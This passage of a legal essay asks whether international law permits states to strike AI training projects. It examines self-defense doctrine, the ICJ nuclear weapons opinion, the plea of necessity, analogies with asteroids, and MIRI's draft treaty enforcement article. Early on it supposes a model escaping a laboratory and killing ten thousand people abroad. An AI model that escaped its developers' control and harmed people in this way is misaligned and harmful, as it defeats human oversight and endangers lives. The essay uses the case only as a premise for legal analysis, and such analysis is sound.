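Terranova has examined how the "unwilling or unable" test would apply to armed groups that attack with AI. In her example, terrorists in a very poor country launch a swarm of partly autonomous drones at crowds in another state. The poor country probably can't stop them, so the present test would allow the victim state to use force there, even if the local government were eager to help. Terranova would drop the word "unable". The victim would first have to offer assistance, and could act alone only if the local government refused any help that was reasonably likely to work. Without that reform,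 she wants the victim to show publicly that it can deal with the threat better than the local government can.

Terranova doesn't apply her analysis to AI companies, but it can be extended to them by analogy. Nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so every government with a leading AI company on its territory, including the American one, is arguably "unable". The test would then make almost every host of a dangerous project a lawful target, and so would barely limit the use of force. Her reform would help by putting a government at risk of attack only if it refused to let in foreign inspectors or accept help in switching off a model.

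But even the widest version of "unwilling or unable" requires an armed attack by the private group. Al Qaeda had already killed thousands, and Islamic State was fighting a war in Iraq. The doctrine answers the objection that a company is not a state, but not the objection that training an AI is not an attack.

The comparison with 2001 fails here. After September 11, states had to accept one new idea, that a private group could be the attacker. To recognize a right to bomb AI projects, they would have to accept preventive force, whether a government or a private company runs the project. For a private company's project, they would have to accept the earlier idea as well.

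An AI disaster that humanity survived might not make it lawful to attack other AI developers. Suppose a model escapes from a laboratory in one country and kills ten thousand people abroad. The victims' governments would have a decent argument for using force against whatever was still running that model, if nothing else could stop it, but not against a company in another country that was merely training something similar. The Bush administration tried to apply the lesson of September 11 to a state that had not carried out the attacks, and other governments refused to accept this.

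They might be less reluctant if the disaster showed that any similar model was likely to do the same, because every other training run would then look much more like a prepared attack. But the evidence would have to be very good, and it would also give most governments and companies a strong reason to stop such training voluntarily, so force would be necessary only against those that continued.

The countries that host the danger are also very different. In 2001 only three governments recognized the Taliban, and Afghanistan had no powerful ally to defend it diplomatically. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so the states that would have to lead a change in the law would also be the most obvious targets of the force it permitted.

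### What the change would look like

If custom did change, it would probably go something like this:

1. An AI kills many people, and investigators can show publicly how it happened and who built it.
2. The Security Council calls uncontrolled AI a threat to peace and affirms the right of self-defense, as it did in resolution 1368.
3. A state attacks another project, or threatens to, and reports this to the Council as self-defense. It states its reason as a general rule, for example that force is lawful against any training run above a certain size whose host refuses inspection.
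4. The same state accepts that the rule applies to its own data centers.
5. Many governments in every region endorse the rule as law, and few protest.
6. States follow the rule again in later cases, including some where the target is a friend, and courts begin to treat it as settled.

The fourth step is the hardest. The United States would have to agree that China may bomb a data center in Texas if Washington refuses inspections, and China would have to agree to the reverse. Neither is likely to agree unless both have already stopped training such models, and then they would be making a rule for everyone else. The Non-Aligned states have resisted such rules for decades. Brunnée and Toope make a similar complaint about the "unwilling or unable" test, which is worded generally but has been applied by states only to countries in the Global South.

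No single state has a formal veto over customary law, but some can come close. The ICJ said in 1969 that a new rule needs support from the states whose interests it especially affects, which for AI would surely include the United States and China. A state that consistently objects while a customary rule is forming can usually claim that the rule doesn't bind it. So if either country objected from the start, it could still insist that the old ban on force protected its data centers, even if every other state had accepted the new rule. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members could also veto the resolution in the second step. The law could still change without the resolution, but the change would lack the quick and nearly universal endorsement that helped the United States in 2001.

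The members of the Non-Aligned Movement could block the fifth step simply by protesting, because they make up well over half of the UN. They might choose not to, since most of them have no frontier AI companies to lose and their people would die too if the warnings are right. But they would have to trust the strongest military powers to use the new right honestly, and few of them are inclined to do that after the war in Iraq.

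Customary law also changes slowly. Sixteen years after September 11, and after years of bombing in Syria, states still had not agreed on whether the "unwilling or unable" doctrine was law. Someone who expects superintelligence within five years would need governments to agree on a much more radical rule in about a third of that time.

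## If a state may fight for its own survival, may it fight for humanity's?

States may not rewrite the law of self-defense in time, but existing law may already contain a justification. The most promising source is an ICJ opinion on nuclear weapons. The judges recognized that every state has a right to survive, and they could not say whether a state facing destruction may use even a nuclear weapon. If the law might allow a state to use a nuclear weapon to save itself, it seems strange that it would forbid the state to bomb one building to save everybody.

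### What the ICJ said about survival

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance". The Court answered in a 1996 advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*.

The Court first asked when a state may use force at all, and found that the Charter's rules are the same for every weapon. The judges held unanimously that a nuclear attack is unlawful if it violates Article 2(4) and does not meet all the requirements of Article 51. The Court then turned to humanitarian law, the rules on how to fight, which forbid weapons that can't distinguish between soldiers and civilians. It thought the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with these rules, but wasn't certain that every use would break them.

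In paragraph 96 of its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ wrote that it could not lose sight of "the fundamental right of every State to survival", and thus of a state's right to defend itself under Article 51 when its survival is at stake. It also took account of deterrence, a policy that many states had followed for years. In paragraph 97 it concluded that it could not decide whether a state may use nuclear weapons in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence", when its survival is at stake.

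In paragraph 105(2)(E), its formal answer, the Court found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally" violate the law of armed conflict, but it could not tell whether this is also true in extreme cases of self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this paragraph, which passed on the president's casting vote.

Judges with opposing views on the legality of nuclear weapons voted against the paragraph. Weeramantry, in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry*, held that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons is illegal in any circumstances. Schwebel (1996), in *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Schwebel*, thought that fifty years of state practice supported their legality in some circumstances. According to *Nuclear Weapons, International Law and the World Court*, all fourteen judges wrote an individual opinion or statement,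 and their views varied widely.

### A doubt about weapons

Higgins (1996), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Higgins*, inferred which question the Court had left open. A nuclear strike that complied with both Article 51 and humanitarian law would be lawful, and the Court can hardly have doubted that, so its doubt must concern a strike that complies with Article 51 but violates humanitarian law. Higgins pointed out that even the nuclear powers had not claimed that such a strike would be lawful, since they accepted that they would have to obey both sets of rules. She also thought the Court should have answered the question, because it is a judge's job to decide which of two competing rules applies.

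Even on the most generous reading, the paragraph is about a state that already has the right to defend itself and is choosing its weapons, so it gives no state a new reason to start a war.

*Separate Opinion of Judge Guillaume* (1996) came closest to recognizing a right to survive by any means. Guillaume wrote that no legal system could deprive its subjects of the right to defend their own existence, and that a state has a kind of "absolute defence" if it uses nuclear weapons when it has no other way to survive. He concluded that states remain free to act as they intend where the law gives no guidance.

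This doesn't help an advocate of strikes much, because Guillaume also wrote that states may use any weapon only under the conditions of the Charter. And if states are free wherever the law gives no guidance, they are also free to build a superintelligence that no treaty forbids. Guillaume quoted the rule from *Nicaragua* that only rules a state has accepted can limit its armaments.

Bedjaoui (1996), the president who cast the deciding vote, disagreed with him about what the Court's indecision meant. In *Declaration of President Bedjaoui*, he insisted that the Court had not left "the door ajar" for nuclear weapons. He argued that an act is not lawful merely because no rule expressly forbids it, and that even a state fighting for its survival must obey humanitarian law.

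### From a state's survival to humanity's

Nobody on the Court was thinking about AI, so an advocate of strikes has to argue by analogy. The argument would go like this:

1. A state may defend itself when its survival is at stake.
2. Its survival matters so much that the ICJ could not rule out even nuclear weapons.
3. The survival of humanity matters more than the survival of any one state.
4. A state may therefore do at least as much to save humanity as to save itself.
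5. Destroying a data center with conventional weapons is much less than a nuclear attack, so a state may do it if this would save humanity.

Few people would dispute the third step. Bedjaoui wrote that it would be "quite foolhardy" to set a state's survival "unhesitatingly" above everything else, in particular above the survival of mankind. He was literally warning only against putting the state first without thinking, but his wording strongly suggests that he ranked mankind higher.

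The argument fails at the fourth step. In the first two steps, the state has a right to fight because of an armed attack, and the Court was unsure only about which weapons it may use. The fourth step turns this doubt about weapons into permission to use force against a state that hasn't attacked anyone. Similarly, if a court can't decide whether a man may use an illegal gun against someone who is strangling him, it doesn't follow that he may shoot a neighbor whose chemistry experiments might blow up the street.

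An advocate's best answer is that self-defense rests on a deeper principle, survival. The ICJ derived the right of self-defense from the right to survive, so perhaps any threat to survival is enough to justify force, whether or not it is an attack. But the sentence in which the Court made that connection also limits self-defense to what Article 51 allows. The Court's later judgment against Uganda rejected force to protect security interests beyond that article.

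Climate change shows why states would be unlikely to accept this version. Rising seas, caused largely by other countries' emissions, may make Tuvalu uninhabitable, but hardly anyone thinks Tuvalu has the right to bomb foreign coal plants. In 2025 the ICJ advised that states' duty to prevent harm abroad covers the climate, but it did not suggest force as a remedy.

Appealing to humanity's survival also adds less to a state's case than it seems to. If everyone dies, every state ends too, so a government that fears extinction can already say that its own survival is at stake. It still has to show an armed attack, and the danger to 190 other states doesn't make that any easier.

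One can think that the law should permit force in such a case, but Schwebel warned his colleagues not to confuse "the international law we have with the international law we need".

### The same principle as a reason not to strike

Bedjaoui cited the survival of mankind as an argument for restraint. A state that uses nuclear weapons to save itself may set off an escalation that kills everyone. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* raises the same problem, asking whether a state's need to defend itself can be reconciled with the need to preserve the human species, and which should give way if it can't.

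Some states told the ICJ that nuclear self-defense can never be proportionate because of the risk of escalation. The court did not try to measure that risk, but it said that any state considering a nuclear response must take it into account. A government considering bombing a nuclear-armed state's data center with conventional weapons has a similar reason to be careful, because the other state might respond with nuclear weapons.

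This argument is less decisive for anyone who, like Yudkowsky, ranks preventing extinction above preventing nuclear war. Someone who holds that ranking strictly should accept a large risk of nuclear war to make extinction slightly less likely. That conclusion follows logically, but it is also a reason to distrust such a strict ranking, which would put a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction ahead of preventing billions of deaths.

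The 1996 opinion may even help the target more than the attacker. If the United States unlawfully bombed a Russian data center, and the strike was grave enough, Russia could fight back in self-defense. Losing one building would not threaten Russia's survival, so this would be far from the extreme case the Court had in mind. But if Russia moved its chips underground or started again, it would face repeated and heavier strikes, and its government might come to believe that the attackers meant to destroy the state. Russia would then claim to be in the situation in which the Court could not say that using nuclear weapons is unlawful.

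### The plea of necessity

The plea of necessity looks more useful to an advocate of strikes, because it doesn't require anyone to have attacked. It is set out in Article 25 of the rules on state responsibility, which the UN International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, completed in 2001. These rules aren't a treaty, but the ICJ has accepted the plea as part of customary law. It can excuse a state for breaking an obligation if this was the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". According to the Commission's commentary, the interest may belong to the international community as a whole, so human survival must surely count.

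There is even a precedent for bombing. In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Cornwall, just outside British waters, and began spilling oil. After other methods failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. The Commission cites the incident as an example of necessity and notes that nobody protested. But bombing a data center on another state's territory would be very different, because the ship was an abandoned wreck at sea, the disaster had already begun, and Liberia had no reason to want the oil left there.

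The peril has to be imminent here too, though the ICJ has been somewhat flexible about the timing. Hungary agreed with Czechoslovakia in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube, but later stopped work, partly because it feared for Budapest's drinking water, and pleaded necessity. The Court said in its 1997 judgment that even a distant peril can be imminent if it is already "certain and inevitable". For AI this test is more permissive than the *Caroline* formula, because a government could in principle act years ahead. It is still very demanding, because the government would need evidence that the disaster was certain and couldn't be the only judge of whether the conditions for necessity were met.

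Force must also be the only way to avert the peril. The plea fails if other means are available, even if they are more expensive or less convenient, so a coalition that could still stop the project by cutting off its supply of chips would have to do that instead.

A state also can't plead necessity if it contributed substantially to the situation, which would be a problem for the likely attackers. The Court held that Hungary could not have relied on the plea even if the peril had been real, because Hungary had helped to bring it about. American companies have developed many of the most capable AI systems and sell the chips that others train on, and the US government has encouraged them. If the danger comes from a worldwide race, the United States and China have done more than anyone else to create it. A country like New Zealand would have a much better claim to the plea but is less able to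 carry out the strike.

Finally, the act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the target state or of the international community. A strike violates the target's territory and may kill its citizens. The Commission's commentary calls for weighing the competing interests reasonably, and human survival would outweigh a building and even many lives if the danger were certain. A strike that seriously risked nuclear war would be much harder to defend, since everyone also has an essential interest in avoiding such a war. Even if the plea succeeded, the attacker might have to compensate the target for its losses.

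### Does every unlawful strike break a peremptory norm?

Under Article 26, a government that met all these conditions still could not use necessity to excuse breaching a peremptory norm, a rule that states cannot exempt themselves from even by treaty. If the whole ban on force is such a rule, necessity can never excuse an airstrike.

Lawyers agree that the ban on aggression is peremptory, but they are less sure about the ban on lesser uses of force. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice quoted an earlier statement by the International Law Commission that the UN Charter's ban on force is a conspicuous example of a peremptory norm. But the Commission's 2022 list of examples included "the prohibition of aggression" and not the broader ban on force. The list is not meant to be complete, so it doesn't settle whether the broader ban is peremptory.

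In 1980, when Roberto Ago was drafting rules on state responsibility for the International Law Commission, its members discussed limited incursions that have nothing to do with conquest, such as entering foreign territory to neutralize a source of trouble that threatens to spread across the border. This describes fairly well what an advocate of strikes wants to do. The Commission left open whether necessity could ever excuse such an act.

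Under the General Assembly's 1974 definition, aggression includes bombarding another state's territory, and no political, economic, military or other consideration can justify it. Good intentions would therefore not excuse a coalition that warned everyone to leave a building, waited until it was empty, and destroyed the AI chips inside with one missile. An advocate could still argue that the strike was too small to be aggression, because the definition lets the Security Council consider the circumstances, including whether an act was grave enough. Such a strike might just fall below that threshold, but a campaign of airstrikes almost certainly would not.

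A plea of necessity has a better chance of excusing cyber sabotage than a military strike. A state that secretly corrupted a training run without hurting anyone would probably violate the other state's sovereignty, but it might not have used force, so it could at least plead necessity. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* accepts that states may invoke necessity for cyber operations, though under the same strict conditions.

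There is also good reason to doubt that necessity can excuse any serious use of force, whatever lawyers decide about peremptory norms. The Charter limits self-defense to armed attacks, and that limit would be pointless if a government that couldn't show an armed attack could plead necessity instead. The Commission seems to have had this problem in mind when it wrote that Article 25 doesn't decide whether states may intervene by force for humanitarian reasons. In its view, the rules on force govern that question.

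The ICJ has not decided the matter either. After NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, Yugoslavia sued several NATO members, and Belgium argued that it had acted partly out of necessity, to save the people of Kosovo. The Court dismissed the case in 2004 because it lacked jurisdiction. Belgium's argument is still one of the few serious attempts to justify a large military operation by necessity, and few other states have adopted it.

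### What asteroids can and can't teach

Asteroid defense is the closest case international lawyers have studied of a threat to everyone. *Enabling Planetary Defense* (2026) describes a comet seen in 2020, with a nucleus about 5 kilometers across, that would have been an existential threat if it had hit the Earth. It also cites the asteroid 2024 YR4, which astronomers discovered in December 2024 and initially gave a 1.3% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032.

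Green (2019) reports in *Planetary Defense* that most scientists now appear to regard a nuclear explosion as humanity's best, or perhaps only, defense against an asteroid or comet in extreme cases. But the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to put nuclear weapons in orbit or station them in space, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions there. A state could therefore break international law by using a nuclear weapon to save humanity.

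In 2020, a working group completed an assessment of the legal problems of planetary defence for the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), in which space agencies prepare for asteroid threats. SMPAG's *Planetary Defence* (2021) summarizes the assessment. Leiden Law Blog's *Impact of an asteroid on Earth* describes two of its questions: whether a state may use a "weapon" in space to repel an asteroid, and what the legal consequences would be if the mission failed. The second question matters because a failed attempt might move the point of impact from one country to another. The assessment gives the views of the group's members, not of their governments, so it is weak evidence of what states accept as law.

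Green examines the treaties and then the grounds on which a state might escape responsibility for breaking them. He tentatively proposes that states prepare a legal exception in advance, with strict limits and safeguards. According to the University of Reading, which publicized his research, he thinks that without such an exception states would act on their own, which would be worse.

This is a good argument, and it partly applies to AI. A government that really believed everyone was about to die would probably not let the UN Charter stop it. States would do better to agree beforehand on who decides, what evidence they need and what they must try first than to improvise in a panic. For AI, this supports negotiating such rules now, but it doesn't show that a state may strike without them.

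The comparison with asteroids fails because an asteroid belongs to no one, so blowing it up is not force against a state. The rules against doing so are mainly arms control treaties. Every party to them would benefit if breaking them stopped the asteroid, and the parties could even agree to suspend them. But a state building a superintelligence would not agree to the destruction of its data center, and the people who might die in the strike would be its citizens.

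To make the cases more alike, suppose a mining company is steering an asteroid into an orbit close to Earth. Its government supports the project and says it is safe, but many foreign scientists think there is a 10% chance that the asteroid will hit Earth and kill everyone. Other states now have to consider destroying the company's spacecraft or bombing its control center on the ground.

Many people would feel that somebody should stop the company, and I think that's reasonable. But the legal questions are now the same as for AI. The company hasn't attacked anyone, the government denies the danger, and Article 51 doesn't mention reckless mining. Destroying an uncrewed spacecraft might be excusable as necessity if the evidence were overwhelming, but bombing the control center would be much harder to excuse.

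The evidence of an asteroid threat would also be much better than it is for AI. Astronomers in many countries can observe an asteroid, calculate its path and check each other's results. The estimated chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth rose to about 3% in February 2025, and within days new observations brought it close to zero. No comparable procedure exists for a training run, so two governments that disagree about the danger can't settle the matter with new observations.

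*Security, Policy and Legal Challenges of Planetary Defense* (2023) calls the international political and legal environment inadequate for dealing with asteroids. States have not agreed on clear rules even when they all want the same outcome, so they will probably find it harder to agree when one of them is the target of military force.

### Does the precautionary principle permit force?

An advocate of force might reply that waiting for certainty is a mistake, and appeal to the precautionary principle. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden partly derive a duty to regulate AI from this principle. The usual version, from the Rio Declaration of 1992, covers serious or irreversible environmental damage, and extinction is irreversible.

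The precautionary principle can support international restraints as well as domestic regulation. In 1999 Australia and New Zealand took Japan to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea over its experimental fishing for southern bluefin tuna. Scientists disagreed about the state of the stock, but the tribunal told the parties to act with "prudence and caution" and ordered a halt to such fishing unless they agreed to it or counted the catch against their quotas. By analogy, a court with jurisdiction over an AI dispute might order a state to suspend a training run before anyone had proved that the run was dangerous. The principle could also support duties to assess risks, share information and let others inspect. Such orders and duties would be significant gains, because a state that wanted to build superintelligence would have to show that it was taking care.

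None of this gives other states a right to use force. Nobody suggested that Australia could sink the Japanese boats if Japan kept fishing. Nor can states use precaution to make up for what the plea of necessity lacks. Hungary pointed to serious scientific uncertainty about the dams, and the ICJ answered that uncertainty alone could not establish that a peril existed.

Governments have heard a precautionary argument for force before. After September 11, Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly argued that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping Al Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. This is close to the reasoning behind preventive war, which most states refused to accept as law.

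The precautionary principle would also apply to the strike. Nobody can say precisely how likely a nuclear power is to retaliate or how far a war would spread, and the damage could be irreversible. An advocate can't demand action on uncertain evidence about superintelligence and then ask for proof that the strike would lead to nuclear war.

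## Can a treaty authorize force against violators and outsiders?

States that find no legal basis for a strike in existing law could try to create one through a treaty like MIRI's draft of November 2025. Governments can consent in advance to some measures against themselves, so the draft could provide legal support for acting against a member that violates it. It would provide much weaker support for acting against a state that has withdrawn, and almost none against a state that never joined.

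### What the draft permits

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would ban AI training runs of more than a trillion trillion computing operations. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many. Members would also have to put any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. An Executive Council would run the agreement, and its only members at first would be the United States and China.

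Article XII covers enforcement, which the draft calls Protective Actions. It states that ASI anywhere on Earth would threaten every member. It then cites the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that self-defense may require pre-emptive action because the threat is so large and fast.

Any member may act alone, against another member or an outsider, without the Council's approval. The member needs "credible evidence" that the target is working toward ASI in breach of the agreement's main rules, or imminently intends to. Sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council should come first, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". That exception could apply so often that the rule has little effect, because the article's reason for acting early is that ASI leaves little time.

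The permitted measures range from cyber sabotage and seizing chips to military strikes on AI hardware. The attacker must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". It may not annex territory or use the strike as a pretext for regime change, and it must state publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop.

Members also promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or answer it with reprisals, sanctions or force. A member whose data center had been bombed would therefore have agreed in advance not to retaliate. But the promise covers only actions that meet the article's conditions, and a government that denies having an ASI project will say the bombing did not meet them.

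The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards and can call for sanctions on a member that attacked without good reason. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the Council works by unanimous consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. Suppose China bombed a data center in Taiwan and claimed to have credible evidence of an ASI project there. The draft forbids using such an action as a pretext for taking territory, and the United States might well call the evidence false. But China could veto any ruling against it and insist that the United States had promised not to retaliate.

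*Article XII*, a parallel version on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, improves this slightly by making the Council report to a conference of all members. It also uses "shall", the ordinary treaty word for a binding duty, where Scher and colleagues mostly use the present tense. This wording matters because the draft's strongest legal argument is that its members have bound themselves.

### The precedents and the coalition

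Scher and colleagues note that similar agreements usually leave the threat of force implicit. They make it explicit because they think their agreement depends on deterrence, and because a written article can define when force is not acceptable. Being explicit is sensible for the same reason Yudkowsky wanted the threat made in public.

The precedents Scher and colleagues cite show that states do attack weapons programs, but in none of them did a treaty permit the use of force. The UN Security Council imposed the sanctions on Iran and, in resolution 1718, punished North Korea for its 2006 nuclear test. The United States and Israel reportedly built Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges, but neither has defended it as lawful. In 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq after it obstructed UN weapons inspectors. They claimed that earlier Council resolutions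 authorized the bombing, but Russia and China disputed this. The strikes on Iran in June 2025 are closest to what the draft proposes, but the attackers did not claim that the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave them a right to bomb. Scher and colleagues half concede the point when they write that states' protecting themselves is "a reality regardless of precedent", which is true of what states do but doesn't show that a treaty can permit it.

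MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) suggests thinking of the agreement more as a defensive military coalition than as arms control. Athens and Sparta were rivals but joined forces against Persia. Churchill, who had always loathed communism, sided with the Soviet Union against Hitler. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. MIRI thinks the United States and China could cooperate in the same way once they understood that superintelligence might destroy them both.

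The comparison explains quite persuasively why rivals might cooperate. It doesn't help much with the law, because in these examples the enemy had already invaded another country. A coalition gets its right to fight from the member that was attacked, and adding more members doesn't create such a right. MIRI admits that the comparison is imperfect and that critics could object that the threat from superintelligence isn't clear, external or even defeatable.

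The two MIRI texts also disagree about what the threat of force is for. Scher and colleagues want it to deter. *The Coalition* argues that deterrence will fail because too many powerful people believe ASI will make them rich or dominant, so the coalition has to make building it impossible. If that's right, members would have to use Article XII quite often, and whether it is lawful matters more.

### A member that cheats

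The draft's legal case is strongest here. A government may consent to foreign force on its own territory, and nothing obvious prevents it from consenting in advance. Even peremptory norms leave some room for such consent. According to the International Law Commission's commentary on state responsibility, a state may validly consent to foreign troops on its territory for a lawful purpose, although no state can consent to genocide.

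African states have gone furthest in authorizing force against one another by treaty. Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act, which they adopted in 2000, gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The Assembly, in which every member has a seat, decides whether to intervene. By ratifying the act, a government accepts that other African states may send soldiers into its territory against its will.

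The Union has never used this power. In December 2015 its Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi, where political killings were spreading, and threatened to invoke Article 4(h) if the government refused to admit it. The government refused, and a month later African leaders decided not to send the force without its consent. The article is good evidence that states will sign such a clause, but it gives little reason to expect them to act on it.

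It is also unclear whether the Union could act without the UN's approval. Article 53 of the UN Charter forbids regional organizations to take enforcement action without the Security Council's authorization. African governments accepted in 2005 that the Council should approve their interventions, though they thought it could sometimes do so afterward. No court has decided the question, but some lawyers argue that a member's advance consent makes authorization unnecessary, because an intervention the state has agreed to isn't enforcement against it.

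The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee for Cyprus is a more worrying example, and it is closer to MIRI's draft because it let each state act alone. Greece, Turkey and Britain promised to protect the new republic's independence and constitution. If someone broke the treaty and the three could not agree on a response, each reserved "the right to take action with the sole aim of re-establishing" the original arrangement. In July 1974 forces led by Greek officers overthrew the president of Cyprus, and Turkey invaded five days later, citing this clause. It then occupied more than a third of the island. Nobody restored the 1960 constitution, and Turkish troops are still there.

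Lawyers disagree about whether "action" in the Treaty of Guarantee ever meant military action. Cyprus had told the Security Council in 1964 that it could not mean this, since Article 103 of the UN Charter puts members' Charter obligations above those of any other treaty. Whoever is right, MIRI's promise that attackers will not pursue wider aims looks much like the treaty's phrase "sole aim", which didn't restrain Turkey.

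Even if advance consent is valid, a government that is about to be bombed will surely try to withdraw it. In its judgment against Uganda, the ICJ held that Congo could withdraw its consent to Ugandan troops on its territory at any time and without formality. But members of the ASI agreement would promise to keep their consent in place, which Congo had not done.

There is a good case for holding members to the consent they gave in advance. If a violator could cancel its consent as soon as the other members caught it, the consent would be worthless. A man who gives a friend his car keys before a party, and tells him not to return them if he gets drunk, hasn't changed the arrangement by demanding them back at midnight. But a country that withdraws its consent may be thinking clearly, unlike the drunk man. Ten years after joining, it may have a different government, which won an election by promising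 to leave the agreement. And bombing a country over its government's objections is what the ban on force exists to prevent.

The answer probably depends on what the state agreed to. If a treaty lets inspectors switch off the chips in a monitored building, after a collective decision under a fixed procedure, it's hard to see why the host should be able to revoke its consent when the inspectors arrive. Article XII is much vaguer, and would have a member agree to airstrikes anywhere on its territory, by any other member, on evidence that the attacker alone has judged credible. A court would be far more reluctant to treat that as binding consent, and the agreement might be void as an attempt to sign away the protection of a peremptory norm.

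### A state that has left

Under Article XV, a member may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. Scher and colleagues took this wording from the Chemical Weapons Convention but set much stricter conditions. Their draft requires 12 months' notice instead of the convention's 90 days, and during that time the departing state must hand over or destroy its large chip clusters and its equipment for making AI chips. After leaving, the state may still face Protective Actions if there is credible evidence that it is working toward ASI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they found little precedent for the measures during the notice period.

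During those 12 months the state is still a member, so its consent still counts. After that, an advocate of force has one respectable argument, that Article XV still binds the state. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out most of the rules on treaties, withdrawal ends a state's obligations unless the treaty provides otherwise, and Article XV does. Investment treaties often keep some obligations in place after withdrawal. Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty in 2016, but the treaty's protection of existing foreign investments in Italy lasts for twenty years after that.

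Accepting airstrikes is a much greater obligation than paying compensation to an oil company, however. The draft sets no end date for a departed state's exposure to attack, so a country that joined once would be exposed indefinitely. It also calls the departed state a non-party, which makes it harder to argue that the state is still bound. Resolution 1718 is a weak precedent for attacking such a state. North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but the Security Council's power over it came from the UN Charter, which North Korea had not left. The resolution also imposed sanctions and did not authorize force.

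Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that the UN does not recognize North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate. Such a dispute would be much more dangerous if its outcome decided whether other states could bomb the country. Finke recommends only four months' notice for withdrawal, because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long. If an outsider suddenly got enough chips to compete, members could then leave in time to stay ahead of it. With 12 months' notice, members couldn't leave quickly when an outsider started to build, so they would be more tempted to attack it.

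A strict exit clause may also keep states from joining. A government that can't predict what AI will look like in ten years has reason to hesitate before accepting a permanent risk of airstrikes. If it stays out, it becomes an outsider, and the treaty is weakest against outsiders.

### A state that never joined

Article 34 of the Vienna Convention says that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. The United States never ratified the convention, but it accepts many of its provisions as custom, and nobody seriously disputes this one. If Russia doesn't join the agreement, the ban on large training runs doesn't apply to it. Article XII makes the same mistake as the TIME article when it refers to outsiders acting "in violation of" the agreement.

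The treaty's members can't give each other permission to bomb Russia if it hasn't joined, however great they think the danger is. Russia has a right under the Charter not to be bombed, and the members can't give away a right that belongs to another state. Scher and colleagues could reply that the treaty doesn't need to bind Russia, since Article XII only gives permission to the members, but that permission would still take away Russia's right.

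The Charter leads to the same result. Its ban on force protects Russia, and under Article 103 the members' duty to respect that ban prevails over their obligations under other treaties. Strictly speaking, Article 103 covers conflicts between obligations, whereas Article XII mostly creates a permission. If anything, this weakens the coalition's position, because no member could claim to be torn between two duties. The one conflict between obligations would come from Article I of the draft, which requires members to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against outsiders. If India closed its airspace to bombers on their way to an unlawful strike, Article 103 would support its refusal to let them through.

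The coalition also cannot claim to be a regional organization, because a group led by Washington and Beijing isn't regional in any ordinary sense. Even if it were, Article 53 of the UN Charter would require it to get the Security Council's authorization before using force.

Peremptory norms could also invalidate the whole agreement. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when states conclude it, and Article 44 doesn't allow the parties to save the rest by removing the offending clause. The ban on aggression is undoubtedly peremptory, so if Article XII authorizes aggression against outsiders, the rules on chips, inspections and whistleblowers could be void too.

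A court would probably try to avoid this, and it could do so by reading "necessary and proportionate" and the reference to Article 51 to mean that members may do only what the Charter already allows. The drafters would be wise to say so outright, as the North Atlantic Treaty does. That limit would save the agreement, but Article XII would then give members no new rights against outsiders.

### Why the label of self-defense doesn't help

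The draft relies on Article 51 because the right of self-defense is available against any state, whether or not it has joined the treaty. If building an ASI were an armed attack, the coalition wouldn't need a treaty to use force. Under current law a training run is not an armed attack, and the members can't make it one by agreeing that it is.

A member that had signed Article XII would find it hard to argue later that a strike on its own ASI project was aggression. But Russia's rights depend on what "armed attack" means in the UN Charter, a treaty among all UN members. Under Article 41 of the Vienna Convention, some parties to a treaty may change it among themselves only if the change leaves the other parties' rights intact.

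If a treaty could authorize force against outsiders, Russia and Belarus could sign one declaring that the expansion of NATO is an armed attack, which they might even sincerely believe, and then use force against Finland and call it self-defense.

### What if nearly everyone joins?

This reasoning looks less secure if 190 states sign the agreement and only two or three refuse. Under Article 38 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty rule can come to bind outsiders as custom. In 1969, the ICJ said that very widespread and representative participation in a treaty might be enough by itself to create such a rule, even within a short time, if it included the states most affected. If the United States and China led the agreement, it would overcome what would otherwise be the main obstacle to a new custom.

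An advocate of the draft can fairly say that Article XII is meant to change the law and that nobody should judge it by the law it would replace. Many accepted rules began as treaties that only some states had joined.

The argument has two weak points. First, a government that refuses to join an ASI ban will certainly object from the start, so it can usually avoid being bound by the new customary rule. Second, if the general ban on force is peremptory, only a later rule of the same rank can modify it. States as a whole would have to believe that the new exception ranks as high as the old ban, and a large number of signatures would not be enough to establish that.

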